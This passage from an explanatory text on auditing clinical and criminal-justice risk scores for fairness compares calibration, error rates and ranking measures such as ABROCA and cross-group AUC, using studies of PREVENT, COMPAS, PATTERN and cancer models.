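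Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used the ECE to compare thousands of chest X-ray models. For the task of recognising X-rays that show no disease, they measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates, because a false positive there means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. Models with smaller gaps in false positive rates tended to have larger gaps in ECE. The correlation was −0.85 for gaps between age groups and −0.64 for gaps between Black and white patients. An auditor who picked the model with the most equal error rates would tend to pick one with less equal calibration. But the auditor could not tell from a gap in ECE which group's risks are too high.

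### When a wrong risk changes a decision

A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the hospital treats everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and sets the threshold at the risk where the benefit of treatment starts to outweigh the harm. The decision is then wrong only if the threshold lies between the patient's score and actual risk.

| Patients | Score | Actual risk | Thresholds that lead to a wrong decision | Result |
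|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 low scorers in A | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% to 4.2% | Needless treatment |
| 680 low scorers in B | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% to 5.9% | Missed treatment |
| 260 high scorers in A | 41.4% | 30.8% | 30.8% to 41.4% | Needless treatment |
| 320 high scorers in B | 41.4% | 50.0% | 41.4% to 50.0% | Missed treatment |

At a threshold of 20%, no decision is wrong, because in both groups the high scorers' actual risk is above 20% and the low scorers' is below it. The miscalibration therefore does no harm as long as nobody uses the scores for anything else.

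A 5% threshold might suit a cheap, safe measure such as an extra blood test. The hospital would then wrongly pass over all 680 low scorers in B, 40 of whom go on to have a complication. At a 35% threshold, as with the risky operation considered earlier, the hospital would wrongly treat all 260 high scorers in A.

All three thresholds flag the same 580 patients, so a comparison of error rates gives the same reassuring result whether the model harms nobody, harms B or harms A. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to check each group's calibration near the thresholds doctors use.

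### Heart risk in the PREVENT equations

Real calibration errors can be as large as those in the example. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. There are separate equations for men and women, and none use race. Doctors use such estimates to decide how intensively to treat a patient, for example whether to prescribe a statin.

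In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared PREVENT's predictions with cardiovascular events over five years among patients of the Duke University Health System in North Carolina. They had complete data for 127,151 patients and formed a larger cohort of 406,230 by filling in missing measurements with the median for the patient's race and sex.

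The C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, was 0.77 for both men and women with complete data. In the larger cohort, which included patients with gaps in their records, it was 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women. Hong and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent across subgroups, but found that the equations modestly underestimated risk. The underestimation was greater in the larger cohort, so patients with gaps in their records had less accurate scores.

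Calibration also varied more across groups than ranking did. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) quotes the researchers on "calibration disparities in disadvantaged populations". They advise health systems to check calibration by subgroup before using PREVENT, and to consider correcting the scores, particularly where treatment depends on a risk threshold. Refitting the model on Duke's data barely changed the ranking and improved calibration only modestly.

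*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each group. The study followed 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, for up to 10 years, and 31,556 of them had a cardiovascular event. It tested the base equation, which uses standard measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and a fuller version that can add a long-term measure of blood sugar, a urine test and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The study's ratio is predicted over observed, so the table inverts it to match the O/E ratio used here.

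| | O/E, base equation | O/E, full equation | C-index, base equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.19 | 1.59 | 0.764 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 1.16 | 1.35 | 0.757 |
| Asian, all groups | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.773 |
| Filipino | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.760 |
| Chinese | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.806 |
| Korean | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.748 |

The base equation ranks adults by risk about equally well in the white and Asian groups, but it underpredicts risk for white adults and overpredicts it for Asian adults. The ratio also varies widely among Asian adults, which the group average doesn't show. It is 0.72 for Korean adults, the same as for group A in the running example, but close to 1 for Filipino adults.

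The full equation predicts less risk for everyone, about 19% less for Asian adults and 25% less for white adults. This looks like a clear improvement for Asian adults, whose ratio is now close to 1, but it moves the white ratio further from 1, so the difference between the two groups is slightly larger than before. Au and colleagues call the miscalibration modest, which is hard to accept for white adults, who had 59% more events than the full equation predicted. Missing data may explain part of the pattern, because most patients had no recent result for blood sugar or the urine test.

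The researchers did not compare error rates. At a single threshold, the true positive rate would probably have been lower for Asian adults, because fewer of them have high scores. An auditor might then have concluded that the base equation misses too many Asian patients and that their scores should be higher, even though their scores are already too high on average.

Errors of this size can change how doctors classify a patient. The base equation predicted 1.5 times as many atherosclerotic events (heart attacks and strokes caused by narrowed arteries) among Korean adults as occurred. If that average error holds at lower risks, a Korean adult with a predicted risk of 6% has an actual risk of about 4%. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* puts the intermediate risk category at 5% to just under 10%, so this person would be wrongly classified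 as intermediate risk.

The same article shows that two models can rank patients about equally well but differ in how accurately they predict the size of the risks. PREVENT and the older pooled cohort equations had almost identical C-indexes, at 0.727 and 0.730. But the older equations overestimated risk in all four risk categories, with ratios of observed to expected events (O/E) from 0.50 to 0.64, while the ratios for PREVENT ranged from 0.81 to 1.15.

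In *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in every racial and ethnic group among 298,276 patients. PREVENT and the older equations ranked patients about equally well, but the older equations had calibration slopes well below 1, while most PREVENT slopes were close to 1. Yan and colleagues interpret the low slopes as evidence of overestimated risk. That makes sense if the slope comes from a line that relates observed risk to predicted risk and starts near zero. On the log-odds scale, a low slope shows only that the scores are too spread out, so an auditor should state which scale a slope comes from.

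Calibration also varies from one hospital system to another. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarises a test in four US health systems. PREVENT underestimated women's risk more than men's at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, but underestimated men's risk more at Mount Sinai. A hospital can't assume that a calibration check from elsewhere applies to its own patients.

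### Four models of colorectal cancer recurrence

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) asked whether leaving race out of a model makes it fairer. They studied 4,230 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The models predicted recurrence within three years, which occurred in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. Doctors could use the predicted risk to decide how closely to monitor each patient.

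The researchers built four models from the same clinical information:

- The race-neutral model leaves out race and ethnicity.
- The race-sensitive model includes them, and lets their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model lets race and ethnicity change the effect of every other input.
- The race-stratified approach fits a separate model for each group.

They tested each model on patients left out of its training data and flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. They chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table shows the gap between the best and worst group on each measure. The row for the balanced error rate is calculated from their results.

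| Gap between groups | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Interaction | Race-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (percentage points) | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| False negative rate (percentage points) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Balanced error rate (percentage points) | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| AUC | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.072 |

An auditor who compared false positive rates or balanced error rates would choose the race-neutral model, but one who tested equal opportunity would choose the race-stratified models because their false negative rates are the most similar across groups.

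Neither leaving race out nor modelling it in more detail gave good calibration in every group. The race-neutral model's calibration looked excellent overall, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.00, but its slope for Black patients was 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). It tended to overpredict risk for Black patients at low risk and underpredict it for those at high risk. In the race-sensitive model, the slope for Black patients was 1.09. The interaction model had a slope of only 0.58 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and the race-stratified models gave similar results. That group had only about 60 recurrences, probably too few to fit these more complicated models well.

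Khor and colleagues found that the race-sensitive model had the most similar calibration across groups, and they conclude that leaving race out can make predictions worse for minority patients. The race-sensitive model also had a wider gap in false positive rates, because including race raises the scores of groups with more recurrences, so the model flags more patients in those groups who stay well. Those patients get extra check-ups, which the researchers consider much less harmful than a missed recurrence.

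Better calibration across the whole range of risks did not always improve decisions at the 5% threshold. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the value of finding recurrences against the harm of false alarms. For Black patients, the race-sensitive model had a much better calibration slope than the race-neutral model but a slightly lower net benefit, at 70.9% of the maximum compared with 72.5%. This can happen because net benefit here depends only on which patients fall on each side of 5%, while the slope describes the whole range of risks.

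Hispanic patients illustrate the problem with group B's low scorers. Among patients whose risk the race-neutral model put below 5%, 6.4% of Hispanic patients had a recurrence, compared with 1.2% of white patients. Doctors who followed the model would therefore have withheld closer monitoring from a set of Hispanic patients whose average risk was above the 5% threshold, although the confidence interval (3.3% to 9.5%) leaves some doubt. With race added to the model, the figure was still 6.1%. Monitoring all Hispanic patients closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the four models.

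### Skin cancer detectors

Dominique and colleagues tested the three leading entries in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs. The winning entry combines the outputs of 90 trained neural networks. The competition ranked its 3,308 teams by AUC, so entrants gained nothing from giving accurate probabilities.

The winning model performed about equally well for each sex and age group on the competition's 10,982 test images, 261 of which showed melanomas. These figures use a threshold at which the model detects 95% of all melanomas. The false positive rates and predictive values by age come from the article's counts.

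| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with melanoma | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| AUC | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| True positive rate | 94% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 28% |
| Share of flagged images with melanoma | about 4% | about 10% |

A flag meant more than twice the risk for an older patient than for a younger one, because melanoma is more common at older ages. Comparing error rates would have revealed almost no problem. The AUCs for men and women were also close, at 0.951 and 0.946, and none of the tested differences between men and women within an age group was statistically significant.

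To look for wrong probabilities, Dominique and colleagues used a test of strong calibration that Jean Feng and colleagues had developed in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. On part of the data, the auditor trains new models to predict where the original model's scores are too high or too low, using characteristics such as age, sex and the place of the lesion on the body.
2. On the rest of the data, the auditor adds up the differences between outcomes and scores for the patients whom the new models single out, giving more weight to larger expected errors.
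3. If the total is larger than chance would produce in a calibrated model, at least one subgroup has wrong scores.

The auditor doesn't have to list the subgroups in advance. The auditor shuffles each characteristic in turn and measures how far the total falls to find out which ones matter.

The test found both overestimated and underestimated risks, with a much stronger signal for overestimation. Apart from the risk score itself, age was the most important predictor of both overestimation and underestimation, even though the two age groups had nearly equal error rates.

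Unlike a calibration curve for each age group, the test does not show whether the model overstated risk mainly for younger or older patients, or by how much. Dominique and colleagues also set the tolerance δ to zero, so with enough data a model with even a trivial error would fail. They tested only the winning entry and two of its networks, so the results do not show how well the other two entries were calibrated.

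On a second set of 603 images, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the error rates showed part of the problem. The winning model's false positive rate was 46% for patients under 65 and 76% for older patients. But its true positive rates were 94% and 97%, so it would again have passed an audit that checked only equal opportunity.

### Points in place of probabilities: PATTERN

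Some tools give no probability to check. PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and other factors. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners can earn credit towards early release by taking part in approved programmes. Those in the lower risk group on both the general and violent versions can earn 15 days for every 30 days of participation, while those in the higher group can earn 10.

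The First Step Act of 2018 created the tool and requires a yearly review of its accuracy and racial neutrality. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. General reoffending means a new arrest, other than for most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years.

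The reviewers had no probabilities, so they could not calculate observed-to-expected ratios. Instead, they tested whether people of different races with the same number of points reoffended at the same rate. One regression predicted reoffending from points and race, which resembles comparing calibration intercepts. Another let the effect of points differ by race, which resembles comparing slopes, and there were few differences. The results are relative to white people of the same sex, so they do not show whether the tool is well calibrated for white people.

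| General reoffending | FPR | FNR | Reoffended, higher risk group | Reoffended, lower risk group | Difference from white people with the same points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.19 | 0.37 | 72% | 26% | – |
| Black men | 0.41 | 0.23 | 66% | 28% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic men | 0.23 | 0.39 | 66% | 27% | −4.3 points |
| Native American men | 0.41 | 0.25 | 83% | 53% | +12.5 points |
| White women | 0.11 | 0.64 | 63% | 27% | – |
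| Black women | 0.13 | 0.57 | 54% | 19% | −7.9 points |
| Hispanic women | 0.09 | 0.69 | 57% | 23% | −4.4 points |
| Native American women | 0.11 | 0.64 | 80% | 47% | +11.1 points |

The last column shows differences in percentage points. A negative number means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people, and a positive number means it underpredicts.

White and Native American women have identical error rates, so PATTERN satisfies equalized odds exactly for these two groups. But at the same number of points, Native American women are 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend. This closely matches the running example. (The sample has only 248 Native American women, so their error rates are rough estimates.)

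The error rates for men also don't show whether the tool overpredicts or underpredicts risk. Comparing men with equal points suggests that it overpredicts risk for Black men, but shows that it greatly underpredicts risk for Native American men. More than half of the Native American men in the lower risk group reoffended. Yet the two groups have almost the same error rates, and both have a false positive rate about twice that of white men. An auditor who saw only these figures would think that the tool treats both groups alike, and too harshly.

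For violent reoffending, error rates and calibration suggest opposite conclusions about the same people. The false positive rate is 0.47 for Black men and 0.29 for white men, which suggests that the tool overstates Black men's risk. But among men with the same points, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to be arrested for a violent offence. Because the extra credit requires a low rating on both tools, overprediction on one hurts Black men, and underprediction on the other may help them.

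All of these comparisons measure reoffending by new arrests, which also reflect where and whom the police patrol. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions, which the National Institute of Justice says could reduce some of the differences.

The Justice Department has also changed the point cut-offs between PATTERN's risk groups, which reduced the tool's racial impact. A new cut-off changes how many people from each racial group receive the higher rating, but it does not change how likely people with a given score are to reoffend. Among people released in the year to September 2018, PATTERN overpredicted Black women's risk of general reoffending by 6.9 percentage points relative to white women, and by 7.9 points among those released a year later.

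## Does the model rank people correctly, within and across groups?

PATTERN ranks prisoners by points without assigning them probabilities. A ranking is enough for some decisions. A clinic with 50 free appointments can offer them to the 50 patients with the highest scores, whether or not those scores are accurate probabilities. The clinic needs patients who will have the event to rank above those who will not. An auditor can check this within each group, but because the clinic's list mixes the groups, the auditor also has to check how patients from different groups rank against each other.

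### Separate ROC curves

An ROC curve shows every combination of true and false positive rates that a set of scores allows. To draw one, the auditor starts with a threshold so high that the model flags nobody, lowers it step by step, and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The curve starts at the bottom left and ends at the top right, where the model flags everyone. Random scores give a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and perfect scores give an area of 1.

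The running example has only two scores, so each group's curve has a single corner, at a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a complication scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one from the same group, with ties counted as half. The patient with the complication scores higher 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80), and the two tie 32% of the time, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 in both groups.

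Many audits check ranking only by comparing AUCs between groups. *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) advises teams that build prediction models for schools to report the "AUC Gap", the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup AUCs. Matos and colleagues also recommend comparing AUCs between groups of patients, but add that a gap between 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60.

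Two groups can have the same AUC even if their ROC curves have different shapes. Suppose a model gives each person either a high or a low score. Among men, 60% of those with the event and 10% of those without it score high. Among women, the figures are 90% and 40%. The AUC is 0.75 for both sexes. If the hospital could accept false alarms for only 10% of the people of each sex without the event, it would find 60% of the events among men but only 22.5% among women, because it would have to pick a quarter of the high-scoring women at random. If it could accept false alarms for 40%, it would find 90% of the events among women and 73% among men. The curves cross, and the differences on either side cancel out in the AUC.

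### The area between two curves

Gardner and colleagues proposed a measure that does not let these differences cancel, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) gives the formula as

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1 along the horizontal axis and ROC(t) is the height of a group's curve at that point. A value of 0 means that the curves are identical. In the example with men and women, the difference in AUC is 0 and ABROCA is 0.115. Like the expected calibration error, ABROCA is an absolute value, so it does not show which group the model ranks better, or where. The auditor still has to look at the curves.

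The absolute value also makes ABROCA sensitive to chance, because two curves drawn from small samples always differ a little and every difference adds to the area. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated models that ranked two groups equally well, with a true AUC of 0.80 in each. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An ABROCA of 0.08 in a small school is therefore about what a model with no difference between groups would produce.

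Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, offers a test of whether a gap in ABROCA could be due to chance. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled value is larger than the real one. If this rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the test often misses real differences. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUCs were at least 0.10 apart. When 90% of the people belonged to one group, or 90% had the same outcome, even 2,000 people were too few to detect a difference of that size reliably.

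These simulations created differences between groups only by changing the AUC, so they provide little evidence about how well the test detects ROC curves that cross but have equal AUCs. Detecting such differences is the main reason to use ABROCA.

### One threshold, two points on the curve

Two groups can have identical ROC curves but different error rates, because the same threshold can fall at a different point on each group's curve. Hospitals usually apply one threshold to everybody.

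In 2025, Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, found this pattern in Dutch primary care records. One set of models predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and another whether a person aged 55 to 84 would develop dementia within five years. These are the results for the logistic regression models trained on both sexes together:

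| | Readmission, men | Readmission, women | Dementia, men | Dementia, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,290 | 22,648 | 14,411 | 16,574 |
| Base rate | 12.2% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| AUC | 0.616 | 0.626 | 0.849 | 0.838 |

The AUCs for women and men were close, but the types of error differed. For readmission, the true and false positive rates were both lower for women than for men, so the model missed a larger share of the women who were readmitted and wrongly flagged a smaller share of those who were not. For dementia, both rates were higher for women.

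The readmission result is unsurprising, since accurate scores usually produce this pattern when one group has a lower base rate. The dementia result is more worrying, because both rates were higher for women even though fewer women developed dementia. Women's scores may have been too high compared with men's.

A calibration curve for each sex could have settled this. Markus instead compared Brier scores, found no clear difference, and concluded that ranking and calibration measures are not enough to assess fairness. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). It reflects both calibration and ranking ability, and it depends on the base rate, so similar Brier scores do not show that calibration was similar. The study's results are a good reason not to rely on AUCs alone, but a much weaker reason to reject calibration checks.

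### A shift that within-group AUCs cannot detect

Suppose an error in the hospital's software halves every score in group B. Patients in B now score 20.7% or 2.1%, while patients in A still score 41.4% or 4.2%. The order of patients within B has not changed, so both groups still have an AUC of 0.80 and identical ROC curves, and ABROCA is still 0. But in a combined ranking, all of A's high scorers now come before all of B's, even though B's high scorers have a higher actual risk.

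To detect the shift, the auditor has to compare patients from different groups. If a patient from A has a complication and a patient from B does not, the patient from A has a 0.80 probability of scoring 41.4%, which is higher than any score in B. Otherwise the patient from A scores 4.2%, which is higher only if the patient from B scores 2.1%. The model therefore ranks the two correctly with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96. If instead the patient from B has the complication, the model ranks them correctly only when that patient scores 20.7% and the patient from A scores 4.2%, which has probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

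Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced this measure and named it the cross-group AUC, or xAUC:

xAUC(A, B) = Pr(score of a person from A with the event > score of a person from B without it).

The cross-group AUC is the area under a cross-ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate of group A against the false positive rate of group B at the same thresholds. Swapping the groups gives a second cross-group AUC, and the difference between the two is the xAUC disparity. The disparity is 0.32 in the example with halved scores.

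Kallus and Zhou applied the measure to the COMPAS data, using their own logistic regression instead of Northpointe's scores, which take only ten values. They split the records of 6,167 defendants at random 50 times, each time training a model on 70% of the defendants and testing it on the other 30%. They also reversed the outcome coding used in most studies of reoffending. Their "positive" cases are people who did not reoffend within two years and their "negative" cases are people who reoffended violently, so a high score means that a defendant seems safe.

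| Who the model has to put in order | Chance of a correct order |
|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender and Black reoffender | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender and white reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender and white reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender and Black reoffender | 0.813 |

The first two rows are the within-group AUCs, which suggest the model works slightly better for Black defendants. The last two are the cross-group AUCs. Their standard errors are about 0.02, so chance cannot explain the gap of 0.21. Random ranking would give 0.50, and Kallus and Zhou describe Black defendants who did not reoffend as nearly indistinguishable from white defendants who did. They point out that Northpointe's comparison of AUCs within each race leaves out every pair of defendants of different races. The cross-group gap was almost the same (0.599 and 0.827) with a second algorithm designed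 to rank people well.

Kallus and Zhou also compared reoffenders of each race with non-reoffenders of both races combined. The model ranked a random Black reoffender as higher risk than a random non-reoffender 77% of the time, but did so for a random white reoffender only 64% of the time. The gap was smaller when they compared non-reoffenders of each race with reoffenders of both races combined. The model correctly ranked Black non-reoffenders as lower risk 70% of the time and white non-reoffenders 78% of the time. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the errors mainly benefited white reoffenders. In one test, the model scored 15 white reoffenders as lower risk than nearly all Black non-reoffenders.

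The description of the outcome does not fit the Brier scores they report, which are about 0.21 for each race, if the model's scores are as well calibrated as they say. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's data from the same county, only 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Giving every white defendant a risk of 12% would produce a Brier score of about 0.11, and a calibrated model cannot have a higher one. The negative cases were probably people rearrested for any offence, not only a violent one.

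### Gaps that accurate scores produce

Accurate scores can also produce a gap in cross-group AUCs, so the gap alone is not clear evidence of bias. The running example still has a gap if the hospital corrects its original scores within each group so that every score equals the actual risk. A's patients then have scores of 30.8% or 2.7%, and B's have 50.0% or 5.9%.

| Scores in the running example | AUC within each group | A's events over B's non-events | B's events over A's non-events | AUC for all patients together |
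|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B's scores halved | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Corrected within each group | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The correction creates a gap exactly as large as the one the software error created, but in the opposite direction. An auditor who wanted equal cross-group AUCs would choose the original scores, which overstate the risk of everyone in A and understate it for everyone in B.

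The gap appears because B's patients have higher risks. Many of B's patients who avoided a complication had a 50% risk, and the model rightly ranks them above patients from A who had a complication despite a 31% risk. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the gap as a wrong assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar chances of being misranked, whatever their group. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) consider a closely related requirement, that people with the same outcome should have the same distribution of scores in every group. They reject it as a test of risk scores because a perfectly calibrated model with equal AUCs can fail it.

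Because Black defendants in Broward County were rearrested at a higher rate, even accurate COMPAS scores would have ranked Black reoffenders above white non-reoffenders more often than white reoffenders above Black non-reoffenders. The figures of 0.604 and 0.813 are therefore not evidence that the model overstated anyone's risk. They do describe a real disadvantage for Black defendants who would not reoffend, much as ProPublica's false positive rates did.

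The same ambiguity appears in data from the Framingham heart study, where Kallus and Zhou's model had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. The model ranked a man who developed heart disease above a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, but ranked a woman who developed it above a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. A hospital that used these scores to allocate preventive care would serve women less well. But middle-aged men have more heart disease than middle-aged women, so accurate scores would also produce a gap in this direction.

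An auditor can distinguish between the two explanations by correcting the scores within each group and calculating the AUCs again. If the cross-group AUCs hardly change, the gap reflects a difference in risk that the model estimated correctly. If they change a lot and the AUC for all patients rises, the model was ranking people from different groups in the wrong order. In the running example, correcting the halved scores raises the AUC for all patients from 0.77 to 0.83.

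Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Fair Predictions* why an overall figure is not enough without this second calculation. They use the concordance index, which resembles the AUC but measures how often the person who has the event sooner has the higher score. They prove that the overall index is a weighted average of the values for every combination of groups, with each combination weighted by its share of the comparable pairs. If people in one group seldom have the event before people in another, the pairs in which they do carry little weight, and the model can rank those pairs badly without much effect on the overall index.

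They also show mathematically that adding a constant to all of one group's scores improves the cross-group ranking in one direction, worsens it in the other, and does not change the within-group values.

### One value for each group

An audit of four groups has 16 within-group and cross-group values to report, and an audit of ten has 100. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose replacing these with one value per group. Their group-level AUC measures how often the model correctly ranks a person who had the event against one who didn't, across all such pairs in which at least one person belongs to the group. A group-level concordance index does the same for the timing of events.

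The researchers tested both measures on PREVENT, the heart-risk equations whose calibration varied so much between groups. They used data on 166,088 patients from Truveta, which collects health records from across the United States. Over an average of about seven years, 1.8% of the patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event.

| | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group-level | AUC, within group | AUC, group-level |
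|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that group-level concordance differs between groups much more than within-group concordance does. Across racial groups, for example, within-group concordance is almost constant, while group-level concordance is clearly higher for Asian patients.

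But the two group-level measures give conflicting results. PREVENT ranks patients with public insurance badly by concordance, at 0.630 compared with 0.816 for those with private insurance. Yet the AUC for publicly insured patients is 0.825, far above their within-group concordance. Hispanic and Asian patients have the highest concordance in the table and the lowest AUC. A health system would therefore worry about publicly insured patients if it used concordance, but about Hispanic and Asian patients if it used AUC.

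The article describes the AUC results as a "related but not identical pattern" and does not explain the reversals, which are hard to account for. So few patients had an event that nearly every pair in either measure consists of one person with an event and one without. The concordance index leaves out pairs in which the second person's records end before the first person's event, but this makes little difference within groups, where the two measures never differ by more than 0.016. A group-level value is a weighted average of the two cross-group directions and the within-group value. Differences in follow-up could change the weights, but they would have to change them drastically to produce the reversals. One of the calculations may also contain a mistake.

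Averaging the two directions can also mislead an auditor about which group has moved down the list. In the running example, after the software error halves B's scores, the group-level AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75 for A and 0.76 for B. It falls for both because the two groups share the same cross-group pairs. An auditor would see that the ranking had become worse, but might conclude that A had lost slightly more, even though B's patients moved down. Wang and colleagues deliberately treat the two directions alike to keep the measure simple.

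One advantage of the group-level AUC over the gap in cross-group AUCs is that it improves when the hospital corrects its original scores. The values rise to 0.85 and 0.84, whereas the gap would get worse.

### Should auditors use cross-group AUCs?

In a review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, Matos and colleagues advise against using cross-group AUCs for now and recommend the ordinary comparison of within-group AUCs instead. They list cross-group AUCs among several extensions of the AUC that lack a clear motivation, enough detail for others to apply them, or thorough clinical validation.

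Work from Wang's team partly answers whether a model ranks people correctly within and across groups. The motivation seems sound because hospitals apply the same thresholds to everyone, and patients from different groups compete for the same places. An audit cannot show whether that competition is fair unless it compares patients across groups. The team has also published its code, and *Towards Fair Predictions* gives a method for patients whose follow-up ends early and proves that the estimates approach the right value as the data grow.

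The measures still lack clinical validation. The PREVENT test shows that the new values differ from the old ones, but not that a hospital would make better decisions by acting on them. The unexplained reversals are another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues write that the measures should not be used alone, do not capture calibration, and are very uncertain for small groups.

Matos and colleagues' preferred comparison also has a serious weakness, because the model with halved scores would pass it. A cross-group AUC is a reasonable way to look for such errors. Kallus and Zhou intended it as a diagnostic tool, and an auditor who finds a gap should check calibration in each group before deciding that anything is wrong.

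### The event rate at the same rank

Another ranking check avoids the problem with base rates because it compares only people at the same rank. The auditor sorts everyone into a single list by score, then compares the groups' event rates at each rank. If 50% of B's patients at some rank have a complication and only 31% of A's do, the model has ranked A's patients too high or B's too low.

The check is closely related to comparing calibration curves, but it doesn't need probabilities, so it works for tools that give only points. The reviewers of PATTERN did something similar when they compared prisoners with equal points. The check also suits cases where the score predicts something other than what the programme is meant to address, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that ranked patients' health needs by their expected costs. It cannot detect an error that affects everyone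 equally, such as scores that are all double what they should be.

When a programme has a fixed number of places, a difference in event rates between groups at the same rank shows how many more people who go on to have the event it could reach with a better ranking. Suppose the hospital can monitor only 320 patients. With the original scores, 580 patients tie for first place, and the hospital holds a lottery among them. On average, it will monitor 132 patients who go on to have a complication. High scorers have a 31% risk in A and a 50% risk in B, so moving one place from A to B would add about 0.19 such patients. If the hospital gave all 320 places to B's high scorers, it would monitor an average of 160 patients who go on to have a complication.

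The original scores have an AUC of 0.80 within groups, across groups and overall. An auditor who compared only these AUCs would find no difference, and the hospital would miss 28 complications that it could have caught with the same number of places.

### Accurate scores and fair shares

Giving every place to group B reaches the most patients who need monitoring, but it leaves out all of group A's patients, who have a third of the complications. Petersen and colleagues argue that such a ranking can be unfair even when the scores behind it are fair. They consider a risk score fair if it gives similar information about each group, meaning that it is similarly calibrated and separates people with the event from people without it about equally well. They treat the fair division of scarce places as a separate question, and one standard they suggest is that each group's share of the places should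 match its share of the events, however many places there are.

Accurate scores usually fail this standard. In Petersen and colleagues' own illustration, two groups of equal size have base rates of two thirds and one third. The scores equal the true risks and the ROC curves are identical, yet the groups' shares of the places are far from their shares of the events, and which group gets too few depends on the threshold. The same happens in the running example, where B has two thirds of the complications. With corrected scores, B gets all of the places if there are 320, but only 55% if there are 580.

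With 320 places, the choice of rule has these effects:

| How the hospital fills 320 places | Places for A | Places for B | Complications among those monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rank, with B's scores halved | 260 | 60 | 110 |
| By lottery among all high scorers | 143 | 177 | 132 |
| By each group's share of complications | 107 | 213 | 139 |
| By rank, with corrected scores | 0 | 320 | 160 |

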